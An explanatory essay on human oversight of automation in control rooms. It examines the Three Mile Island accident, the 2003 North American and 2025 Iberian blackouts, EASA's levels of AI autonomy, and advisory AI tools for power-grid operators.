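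In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies applications by the human's role. At level 1, the AI assists a person by improving her information (1A) or helping her choose what to do (1B). At level 2, the two work as a team, and the AI can decide and act while she oversees it. They may cooperate, with the AI doing tasks allotted to it in advance (2A), or collaborate, sharing a goal and redistributing the work as needed (2B). Level 3 is advanced automation, with little human oversight (3A) or none (3B).

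On EASA's scale, SMART would be at level 1B because it recommends and people choose, although EASA has no authority over it. DIRC looks like level 2B, since the controller and the software keep adjusting who does what. ARGOS would be at level 2 as long as a controller actually oversees its clearances, and would move towards level 3 if the controller dealt only with the cases it handed back. Bluebird's agents have no obvious place yet, because the level depends on how a human controller would work with them, and the same agent could advise a controller or run the sector.

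EASA's levels separate advice from action and fixed tasks from shifting ones, but they describe one AI system and the person who uses it. In 2002 the controller in Zurich did not use TCAS, and TCAS contained no machine learning. A similar conflict could occur if ARGOS or DIRC sent an aircraft down just as TCAS ordered it up. Pilots now have a clear rule for that case, but the controller supervising the software would still need to see both orders and know that the software will stop giving its own orders.

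## Three Mile Island: operators with a wrong picture of the reactor

The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had far more time than the controller in Zurich. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the plant's Unit 2, and water drained from the reactor's cooling circuit for 2 hours and 22 minutes before the crew shut a backup valve. They could have shut the backup valve from the control room at any time, but they believed that the relief valve had closed and that the circuit held enough water, or even too much. About half of the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, but Unit 2 never ran again.

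President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Readers can use its report to compare what the plant was doing with what the four men on shift thought it was doing. They were supervisor William Zewe, foreman Fred Scheimann, and operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust.

### The pressuriser

Pumps in a reactor of this kind push water through the core, where it gets very hot but doesn't boil because it is under high pressure. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate supply, the feedwater, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. A tall tank called the pressuriser, partly full of water with steam above it, keeps the pressure in the reactor's circuit steady. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens and lets steam out through a drain pipe. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can close a second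 valve, the block valve.

In normal operation the pressuriser is the only part of the circuit that contains steam, so its water level indicates how much water the whole circuit holds. Unit 2 had no gauge for the water level in the reactor. The operators had learned to keep the pressuriser's level within limits and never to let it fill with water, or "go solid". A full pressuriser has no cushion of steam, so a small change in the amount of water changes the pressure sharply and can damage the plant.

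### The first eight minutes

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped. Automatic systems shut down the turbine within 2 seconds. The steam generators were no longer removing enough heat, so the reactor's water warmed and expanded, and the relief valve opened at 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 above normal. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. Decaying material in the fuel still gave off about 6 per cent as much heat as before. The crew correctly recognised all this as a normal automatic shutdown.

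The relief valve should have closed 5 seconds later, when the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi. It stuck open, but a light on the panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether electric power was reaching the mechanism that opened the valve, so it went out when the control system cut the power, whether or not the valve closed. Showing whether the valve was open would have required a position sensor on the valve or a flow sensor in the drain pipe. An operator who can see both the command and the valve's state can tell that the valve is stuck when the two disagree.

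The crew made another mistake at almost the same moment, when an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running and assumed that the steam generators were getting water. A valve was closed on each of the two supply lines, and the generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Eight minutes into the accident, someone realised that no water was arriving. Faust scanned the valve lights, found the two closed valves and opened them. He could correct his belief as soon as he looked because these lights showed the valves' actual positions. The commission judged that the delay hardly affected the outcome, though it distracted the crew.

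The crew's most damaging mistake concerned the water level. From 48 seconds into the accident, the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell. At two minutes, two high-pressure injection pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The level kept rising, and Frederick concluded that the pumps were overfilling the circuit. About two and a half minutes after they started, he shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew also began to drain water through the let-down system, the pipework that normally removes small amounts.

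At first Frederick was partly right, because the circuit was gaining more water than it lost. But the boiling point of water falls with pressure, from about 647 degrees Fahrenheit at the reactor's normal pressure to about 577 degrees at 1,300 psi. About a minute after he cut the injection, the pressure was low enough for water in the circuit to start boiling. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so it pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, towards the open valve. The gauge now showed a high level while the reactor was losing water. The crew had learned that a high level means plenty of water, but this is true only while there is no steam elsewhere in the circuit.

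### Overriding the emergency cooling

The controls worked as designed, with the crew on-the-loop for coolant injection. In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost some 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of its capacity, or an average of 320 gallons a minute. At their initial rate, the pumps could have supplied about three times that average loss, but after the crew overrode them they supplied less than a third of it. The commission concluded that if the crew had left the pumps on, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience for the owner.

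This is a problem for Shneiderman's claim about control centres. This function was highly automated at Unit 2, and the operators had full authority over it. They also had a clear mental model, and firmly predicted that the circuit would soon fill completely with water. The prediction was wrong, and their authority let them act on it. If Shneiderman means an accurate model, designers and trainers have to show that the model is accurate in rare cases as well as common ones.

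Locking the operators out would have carried its own risk, because emergency pumps sometimes start when nothing is leaking, and a crew that can't stop them may really fill the circuit. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told operators of similar reactors to leave injection running until the water was well below its boiling point, usually by at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The operators kept the override, but its use now depended on a measurement directly related to the danger.

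### Explaining away the evidence

About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, a common problem in large plants, and Faust recalled that the panel "wasn't giving us any useful information". The crew noticed several signs of the leak over the next two hours, but they had other explanations for some and did not understand what the rest meant.

| Time | What the crew saw or heard | Cause | What they concluded or did |
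|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The relief valve's drain pipe was unusually hot | Steam and water escaping through the valve | The pipe was still cooling after the valve's brief opening |
| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the sump under the containment building | The drain tank was overflowing | They did not know the source, and by 4:39 had stopped the sump pumps in case the water was radioactive |
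| 4:20 | More neutrons than normal in the core | Steam was displacing water around the fuel | They did not recognise the sign |
| Around 4:20 | Rising heat and pressure inside the containment building | Escaping steam | They turned on coolers and fans |
| After 5:00 | The reactor's four main coolant pumps shook violently | The pumps were moving steam mixed with water | They feared damage and shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the others at 5:41 |

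The hot pipe was the most direct evidence that the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure gave 200 degrees Fahrenheit as the sign of an open relief valve, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and Zewe had seen readings of about 198 degrees, sometimes just over 200, in ordinary operation. The crew had grown used to a temperature at which the procedures called for action. Zewe remembered a reading of around 230 during the accident, which seemed only a little worse than usual, but the plant's records show that the temperature reached 285.

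Suppose an operator thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the relief valve is open, and then gets four readings, each three times as likely with the valve open as with it closed. If the readings are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{2}{98} \times 3^4 = \frac{162}{98}$$

which is a probability of about 62 per cent. An operator who finds an innocent explanation for each reading as it arrives will treat it as equally likely either way, and will still be at 2 per cent after all four. The numbers are invented, and the real readings overlapped as evidence because one leak caused them all. But the example shows why a wrong mental model can survive a long run of warnings that would look alarming together.

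The high water level made things worse, because it seemed to rule out a leak. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and was surprised to find a high level together with low pressure. He told the commission that the two had "always performed consistently". A leak at the top of the pressuriser can raise the water level. An operator who has never learned this is close to Sheridan's case of someone who has ruled out the true state, and more readings will not help him much until someone suggests such a leak.

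### A question from outside

At about 6 a.m. Kunder joined a telephone call with three managers and engineers outside the control room. One of them was Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor. Rogers asked whether the block valve was shut. Kunder didn't know, so he sent someone to find out and was told that it was. The operators shut the valve at 6:22, and the pressure began to rise.

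The commission could not establish who deserved the credit for closing the block valve. Frederick testified that a supervisor from the incoming shift had suggested it, and many later accounts credit that supervisor, Brian Mehler. But Frederick also said that the crew had closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. In either version, Rogers and Mehler had an advantage as newcomers. They had not spent two hours accounting for the readings one at a time, so they could consider the low pressure and the high level together. The crew could also test for a leak easily. If the relief valve had already shut, closing the block valve would have changed almost nothing, so they could try it without being convinced there was a leak.

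After the valve was closed, the crew still thought the reactor was full and did not restart full injection for almost an hour. They then ran it for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water, with parts of it at 3,500 to 4,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,900 to 2,200 degrees Celsius). In testimony published by the NRC, a witness described a later stage, when the circuit was very hot and a coolant pump would not start. The people in charge still weren't worried that the core might be uncovered, because the pressuriser level was high.

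Another crew had already made the same mistake and recovered from it. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier. According to the blogger Devanney in *A Little Background*, the operators had no direct indication of the valve's position and assumed that it had closed. They realised their mistake after about 23 minutes. Their reactor had been running at only about 9 per cent power, so they had much less heat to remove and more time. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, defends the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The Kemeny Commission largely agreed, blaming the operators' training for helping to turn a small event into a serious one.

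The Davis-Besse event could have prepared operators elsewhere. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his colleagues that crews might cut injection too early in a similar event, and asked the company to send its customers clear instructions. Those instructions had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of its accident thirteen months later. Operators can foresee only behaviour that they or their trainers have seen or worked out, and Babcock & Wilcox knew of a case that its customers' crews did not know about.

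### What changed in control rooms

The NRC required plants to install direct indicators of whether relief valves were open, and instruments that show how close the reactor's water is to boiling. The operators at Unit 2 could have worked out how close it was from a temperature, a pressure and a steam table, but only if they had thought to check. Plants also added a safety parameter display, which gathers the main evidence about five functions that must be maintained in any accident: control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, integrity of the cooling circuit, control of radioactivity, and the condition of the containment building. With this display, an operator can see that cooling is failing before she knows which valve has failed.

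Emergency procedures changed in the same way. The older ones were event-based, so the crew had to identify the accident before opening the procedure for it. A crew that didn't believe there was a leak would not open the procedure for leaks. Symptom-based procedures start from measured conditions. If the water is too close to boiling, operators keep injecting water whatever the cause, and can diagnose the accident later. This takes much of $t_{\text{diagnose}}$ out of the time margin for the most urgent actions. Crews still have to interpret conflicting readings, though, and the procedures still depend on accurate instruments.

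Training moved from a few days a year on another plant's simulator to regular practice on full copies of the crew's own control room. Instructors can now simulate a valve failure and let a crew see the pressurizer level rise as the reactor empties. The NRC also required a shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps to assess an accident without operating the controls. The advisor gives the crew something like the outside view that Rogers and Mehler brought, but an advisor who has been in the room since the first alarm may come to share the crew's mistake.

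Two NRC documents guide the review of control rooms. NUREG-0700, first published in 1981, gives detailed guidelines for displays, alarms and controls. NUREG-0711 covers how a company designs the control room. Reviewers check whether the designers studied earlier accidents, decided sensibly which tasks to automate, analysed what operators must do, and tested the finished room with real crews on a simulator. The design process matters because a panel can have clear labels and well-placed lights and still lack a measurement the crew needs.

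Better displays also need working instruments. In 2011 a tsunami cut nearly all electric power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the operators of Unit 1 lost most of their readings. When they regained a water-level reading that evening, it showed water above the fuel, though the core was already uncovered. As at Three Mile Island, operators saw a reassuring level while the reactor was losing water, but at Fukushima the gauge itself was wrong.

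### Digital control rooms

Newer control rooms replace walls of gauges and switches with workstations and large shared screens. Computerised procedures can fetch the readings for each step and check them against the limits, which saves time and prevents some slips. But an operator may have to call up a page to see a reading that used to have a fixed place on the wall. The software can also repeat the 1979 mistake of taking a "close" command as proof that a valve has closed. The operator then sees the step ticked off, and she has less reason to question that tick than Frederick had to question the dark light.

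Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, tried to estimate how operators' situation awareness changes during an event. They used 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2007 to 2021 to find how 11 factors, such as training, teamwork and stress, depend on one another. From these they built a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates the probability of good awareness from one moment to the next. It can also take in physical signs such as skin conductance and pupil size. Training quality and stress had the greatest influence on loss of awareness.

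Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict operators' scores on a standard questionnaire, and tested it on a simulated leak from the reactor's circuit into a steam generator. The predictions were off by 13.8 per cent on average, or nearly 3 points on a score of 20. They report no statistically significant difference between predicted and actual scores, but a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

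The larger problem is that the questionnaire asks operators to rate their own awareness. The crew at Three Mile Island might have rated themselves well on knowing how much water was in the reactor, even though they were wrong. Researchers can instead freeze the simulator without warning, ask the operators what the plant is doing and what it will do next, and compare their answers with the simulator's data. This interrupts the work and isn't possible in a real plant, but it tests whether the operators' beliefs are true. A program that warned of stress or falling attention could still be useful on shift, as long as nobody assumed that a calm crew understood the state of the plant.

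### Reactors with distant operators

Some developers of small reactors want to avoid any dependence on operators. The NRC's new licensing rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 (American Action Forum, 2026) and recognises a class of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants. According to eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, such a plant must meet its safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that these plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually NRC-licensed ones.

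Operators may still harm a plant that needs no action from them. Unit 2's injection pumps needed no operator action for the first few minutes, and the harm came when the crew reduced their flow. Reviewers of such a plant's design therefore have to consider what operators could switch off, as well as what they might fail to do.

In *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, published on 1 May 2026, the NRC proposed a further rule, Part 57, for very small reactors. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* gives two entry criteria. An accident must not expose anyone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly three years of natural background, and the reactor must hold no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material, about an eighth of what Unit 2 held. A reactor with less fuel produces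 less heat after a shutdown, which usually leaves more time before harm occurs. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* quotes an NRC official who compares the risk to that of research and test reactors.

The NRC has become open to remote operation but has not given general permission for it. Its staff had earlier listed remote and autonomous operation among the policy questions to settle for microreactors. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* describes remote operation as an allowable approach under Part 53. The NRC asked for public comments on remote operation under Part 57 by 15 June 2026. In *Part 57*, Devanney reads the proposal as leaving remote operation possible and allowing a plant to have no staff on site if the NRC approves. He also notes that it would not require a simulator at each plant. That would save money and may be reasonable if the reactor can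 stay safe without operator intervention, but operators would need another way to practise for rare events.

Distance may matter less than it seems, since the crew at Three Mile Island couldn't see the relief valve either and depended on instruments just as a remote crew would. But they also had people on site. Someone in a neighbouring building telephoned Frederick about the water in the sump, and a technician later walked through that building with a portable radiation detector. A remote operator without staff at the plant would need fixed instruments to detect the water and radiation, and would also depend on the communications link. If the link fails and the screen keeps displaying the last values received, a reactor in trouble will look steady. Each reading should therefore show its age, and disappear or change colour when it is too old to trust.

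## Power-grid control rooms: the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On 14 August 2003, the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in northern Ohio, stopped receiving alarms while its screens still looked steady. Its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. This contributed to the largest blackout in North American history, and by 4:15 p.m. the area without power was home to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in under 90 seconds. The Spanish operators knew more about their grid than FirstEnergy's had, but they had to manually switch the equipment that might have helped, and the last stage of the collapse took less than half a minute.

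### What runs by itself

A power grid stores very little energy, so generators have to match demand second by second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. Large generators have governors, which respond within seconds by letting in more steam or water. A central program called automatic generation control then adjusts the output of selected power plants over the next few minutes. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off whole blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid, a step called load shedding.

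Relays also protect the power lines. The most common kind measures the voltage and current at one end of a line and divides the voltage by the current, $Z = V/I$. A short circuit, for example through a tree, lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops sharply and the relay opens the circuit breakers, which engineers call tripping the line. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the relay waits longer the farther away the fault seems to be. It trips the line at once for a fault on the nearest 80 per cent of the line and after a slight delay for one near the far end. It waits longer still for a fault well beyond the line, because it is only a backup for the relays there.

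Operators work on a much slower scale, as these typical times show:

| Function | Time scale | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Relays and circuit breakers | Less than a tenth of a second for a nearby fault, a second or more for a distant one | Machine |
| Automatic load shedding | Usually under a second once the frequency is too low | Machine |
| Generator governors | Seconds | Machine |
| Automatic generation control | New signals every few seconds, with effects over minutes | Machine, following schedules that people set |
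| Telemetry and alarms | Seconds | Machine reports, operator interprets |
| State estimator and contingency analysis | Every few minutes, or on request | Machine calculates, operator interprets |
| Switching lines, changing generation, manual load shedding | Minutes to an hour | Operator |
| Plans for generation and maintenance | Hours to days | Planners |

A relay acts in a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to stop it, so operators are not really on the loop for line protection. Human control lies with whoever chose the settings, as it does with an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant.

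### What the operators see

Units at each substation measure voltages and power flows, record which breakers are open, and send the results to the control room every few seconds. Software there raises an alarm when a breaker changes position or a reading is outside its limits. Operators depend on these alarms because nobody can watch every reading on a large grid.

The readings are also incomplete and slightly inaccurate. A program called a state estimator looks for the set of voltages across the whole network that fits them best. If $z_i$ is a reading, $\sigma_i$ the typical error of its meter, and $h_i(x)$ the reading that the meter should give when the network is in state $x$, the program minimises

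$$J(x) = \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The functions $h_i$ depend on a model of which lines are in service, and an error in that model can ruin the result. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and one has tripped, but the model still includes both. The meters read 600 megawatts (MW) on one and 0 on the other. In the model, identical lines must carry equal power, so the best fit is 300 MW on each, which is 300 MW away from both readings. If the meters are usually accurate to within 10 MW, $J$ is $2 \times 30^2 = 1{,}800$, whereas a good fit would give about 1. A value that large indicates an error but doesn't identify it, so someone has to find the faulty entry.

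Contingency analysis starts from the estimated state and calculates what would happen if the grid lost each important line or generator in turn. Operators need this to meet the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid be able to survive the loss of any single component. After a loss they have to prepare for the next one, and the North American rules of 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes. They may therefore have to act based only on a calculation, while every line is still within its limits.

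### 14 August 2003: silent alarms

Four organisations were watching the Ohio grid. FirstEnergy ran the north of the state and American Electric Power (AEP) ran an area to the south. Each had a reliability coordinator that oversaw a wider region. FirstEnergy's was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) and AEP's was PJM.

FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated. The server running the program failed at 14:41. A backup server took over automatically, but the program was still stalled after the transfer, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed in 1 to 3 seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line, and the Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed.

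The company's IT staff received automatic pages about the servers. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and thought they had solved the problem, although the alarm program was still frozen. They had not told the operators that the servers were down, and did not ask whether the alarms had come back. An operator first told them about the alarm problem at 15:42.

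Most of the system still worked, and it went on collecting accurate data and sending them to AEP and MISO. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have gone through the displays one by one, although this is slow. But they saw no alarms, just as they would have if the alarms were working and nothing was wrong. Engineers can prevent this confusion fairly cheaply by having the alarm program send a test signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds if the signal doesn't arrive. FirstEnergy had no such warning, although its alarms had failed before.

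MISO might have caught the problem, but its state estimator was effectively unavailable for almost four hours. At about 12:15 the program could not match its readings to its model of the grid because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic run, scheduled every five minutes, while he looked for the cause. He had good results by 13:07 and went to lunch without switching the automatic run back on.

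Someone discovered this at about 14:40, but by then the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped and the model was wrong again. A system engineer suspected that line, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. A call to PJM at about 15:30 established that it was not, and the estimator was working again by 15:41. According to the Task Force's simulations, losing Stuart-Atlanta made no significant difference to the flows on FirstEnergy's lines, and it mattered only because one wrong entry in the model disabled the calculation for a whole region.

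### The calls and the lines

FirstEnergy lost three of its main 345-kilovolt (kV) lines while both tools were down. Harding-Chamberlin tripped at 15:05 while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Hanna-Juniper followed at 15:32, carrying 88 per cent, and Star-South Canton at 15:41, carrying 93 per cent of its emergency rating. All three had touched trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, which grew hotter and sagged lower.

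MISO received a signal that breakers on the first line had opened, but its software did not link the breakers to the line, and its operators did not recognise what had happened. FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis and expected its staff to run it manually when they had doubts about the grid. Because there were no alarms, staff had few doubts and did not consult it.

FirstEnergy's operators received the missing information by telephone. At 14:32 AEP called about the Star-South Canton line, which had briefly tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier, but the operators had seen no sign of this. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that its own substation had confirmed the event, and the operators again said they had seen nothing. A minute later AEP decided to treat its relay data as a "fluke". From 15:35 a power plant, a second FirstEnergy control centre and the Perry nuclear plant all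 reported disturbances, and one operator thought the trouble might be "somebody else's problem".

Some of the clues were confusing. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a short circuit but named the wrong line, and the operator could see power still flowing on the line they named. At 15:56 PJM called about a dangerous overload on another main line, Sammis-Star. FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload and still believed the fault lay with AEP.

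FirstEnergy's operators trusted their panel over callers who had seen evidence of tripped lines, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had explained away readings on their own panel. In the FirstEnergy operators' experience, a line that tripped set off an alarm. That was correct when the control room was working, but they didn't know that their alarms had failed. Checking the breaker positions for the line that AEP kept calling about would probably have exposed the failure. The operators also rarely told each other about the calls. One sat across the hall from the rest, each kept a handwritten log, and the room had no wall map that would show a line out of service.

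### When people could still have acted

Power from the three lost lines shifted onto the smaller 138 kV network, where sixteen lines eventually failed. At 16:05:57 Sammis-Star also tripped, because a relay treated an overload as a short circuit, not because of a tree. The voltage at one end had fallen to about 91 per cent of normal and the line was carrying 120 per cent of its rated load. This made $V/I$ roughly a quarter lower than at full load and normal voltage, which was low enough to trigger the relay.

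The Task Force regards this as the last moment when anyone could have prevented the cascade. Relays on other lines reacted to overloads in the same way, and within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

An estimate of the time margin can therefore use 16:05:57 as the deadline. If FirstEnergy's alarms had been working when the first line tripped at 15:05:41, the operators would have had 60 minutes to act. They might have needed 2 minutes to notice the loss, 10 to run a contingency analysis and understand it, 5 to decide what to do, and 20 to change generation and cut off some customers. That leaves a margin of 23 minutes, which would still be positive if each of these guesses were 50% longer. However, the second line tripped after only 26 minutes, so even a crew that met the 30-minute rule could have lost that line.

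At 15:45, when the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, only 21 minutes were left. If diagnosis took another 10 minutes and the decision 5, the operators would have had 6 minutes to cut off customers. FirstEnergy could do this by remote control in only a few places, and elsewhere had to send people out to operate switches. If that took 30 minutes, they would have finished 24 minutes too late. With remote switches that worked in 3 minutes, they would have had 3 minutes to spare.

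The delay also increased the load that operators would have had to disconnect. The Task Force's modelling suggests that disconnecting 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service, but that 1,500 MW would have been needed just before it tripped. Changing which plants generated power would not have been enough, and the relief that AEP was trying to arrange with PJM would hardly have reduced the overload.

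An operator who cuts off power to a city to prevent a blackout cannot prove that the blackout would have happened. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. This protection could shorten $t_{\text{decide}}$ as much as any new display. The Task Force also called for better real-time tools, wider use of automatic protection and, above all, mandatory reliability standards, which Congress provided for in 2005.

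### 28 April 2025: rising voltage in Spain

Better alarms would not have given the Spanish operators enough time. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the official investigation by a panel of 49 experts, led by two chairs from grid companies that the blackout had not affected. The panel's final report, published on 20 March 2026, attributes the blackout to a combination of causes, most of them related to voltage.

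Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it. When voltage is too high, operators can connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

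In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the Iberian grid twice, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the control rooms responded by reducing exports from Spain to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and changing how the direct-current link to France operated. These measures stopped the swings, but they left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the swings.

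At 12:32 the voltage on the 400 kV network was still below 420 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had these plants run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they delivered. If that proportion was a fifth, losing 500 MW of output also removed 100 megavars of absorption, just as the voltage was climbing.

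The power plants did what anyone who knew the rule would have expected, but the consequences were undesirable, so Sheridan and Hennessy's second dimension of trust was missing. A plant that responds to the local voltage is harder to forecast because its reactive power depends on conditions around it, but it counteracts the rise in voltage. On a grid with a lot of solar and wind power, the drawbacks of the simpler behaviour outweighed its benefits.

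ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, reports that a transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, taking 355 MW of generation with it. Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, followed a second later by another 928 MW across five provinces. Each disconnection further reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and triggered the next. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first large trip, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Digital Substation reports that Spain and Portugal lost all their demand, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively.

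### Was manual action too slow?

About 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected at 12:32. Operators could not connect the rest in time to help because they had to choose and switch each reactor by hand. If an operator had taken 15 seconds to notice the voltage rise, 30 to judge that it was not another swing, 15 to choose a reactor and 30 to connect it, she would have needed 90 seconds for a single reactor. The Granada transformer tripped 57 seconds after the rise began, 33 seconds before she would have finished. To be in time, she would have had to start before 12:32, when the voltage was within its limits and another dip still seemed possible.

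Manual action was too slow in that final minute, and the grid was already in a poor state. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to the panel's simulations. Several conventional plants had not been supplying the required voltage support. Spain also allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, but some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, which left no margin. Other generators disconnected below the limits that applied to them. Operators could not see or control most rooftop solar panels, many of which also shut down automatically.

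The automatic defences did not save the grid either. Load shedding worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation and falling frequency. Cutting off customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded, which tends to push voltage up. In Ohio, relays had also followed their rules correctly, but the rules were wrong for the situation. Both cases suggest that faster automation is not enough, because someone still has to foresee the kind of failure it will have to handle.

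Power Magazine reports that the panel advised grid companies to introduce automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives a more cautious version, in which such situations need detailed analysis and, where appropriate, a common European approach. The panel also wants generators to respond to voltage wherever possible, control rooms to see their reactive reserves in real time, and defence plans to recognise fast voltage rises. Its recommendations are voluntary. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, replied that it "did not fail" and that many of the changes were in place or under way. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, though the panel did not set out to assign blame.

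There is a case for automating the reactors with a carefully chosen rule. A controller that reacted instantly might have connected and disconnected reactors with every swing at 12:03. A simple rule would avoid this, such as connecting a reactor after the voltage has stayed above 415 kV for ten seconds and disconnecting it only below 395 kV. The rule would be less precise than a more sophisticated controller, but the loss seems small here, and an operator could foresee both actions from the voltage on her screen. She would set the thresholds and keep enough reactors in reserve instead of choosing each switching action.

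### AI assistants for grid operators

Grid companies are interested in AI mainly because operators have more to watch and less time to decide. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), of the French transmission operator RTE, argued in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that adding monitoring screens could not keep up with the growing number of applications and uncertainties. They proposed an assistant that would exchange information with the operator through a single interface.

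RTE had already started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), in which software agents keep a simulated grid running through line failures and changing demand. An agent can change generation, but it is often cheaper to redirect power by reconnecting lines within a substation. A substation with ten connections and two busbars, the metal bars that join them, has $2^9 = 512$ arrangements, and three such substations together have about 134 million. Nobody can compare them all by hand, so software could find a solution that an operator would miss.

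The early agents acted alone. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a later competition in which an agent also had to warn an imaginary operator when it predicted that it would struggle. Each warning used up part of an attention budget, so an agent could not raise alarms all the time. This is a sensible way to discourage silent failure, but an agent can warn only of problems that its own confidence measure detects.

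*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a prototype that keeps the operator in the loop. The software monitors the grid, and when it finds an actual or expected overload, it searches for sequences of actions that would remove it. It produces its recommendations in less than three seconds. The operator examines them and confirms one, and the display then shows the result.

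AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, grew partly out of the L2RPN work and covers railways and air traffic as well as electricity. It studies AI that advises people, AI and people that learn from each other, and AI that acts autonomously. In practice, the grid tools are still advisory. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls AI-based decision support in control rooms "still in its infancy" and describes GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch grid company TenneT that offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves full control with them.

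Grid operators give their software different amounts of authority. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, generative AI software for analysing reports of equipment outages, which staff had been searching by keyword. RTE has installed automatic zone controllers in parts of France that can reduce wind and solar output when a local line is about to overload. These controllers use conventional optimisation and have more authority than any of the AI assistants.

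| Software | Where it runs | What it may do without approval |
|---|---|---|
| L2RPN agents | Simulated grids | Switch lines and change generation |
| Prototype for AI-assisted control | Research demonstration | Monitor the grid and search for remedies |
| GridOptions | TenneT | Prepare plans |
| Genie | Trial in California | Analyse outage reports |
| RTE's zone controllers | Parts of the French grid | Reduce wind and solar output within set limits |

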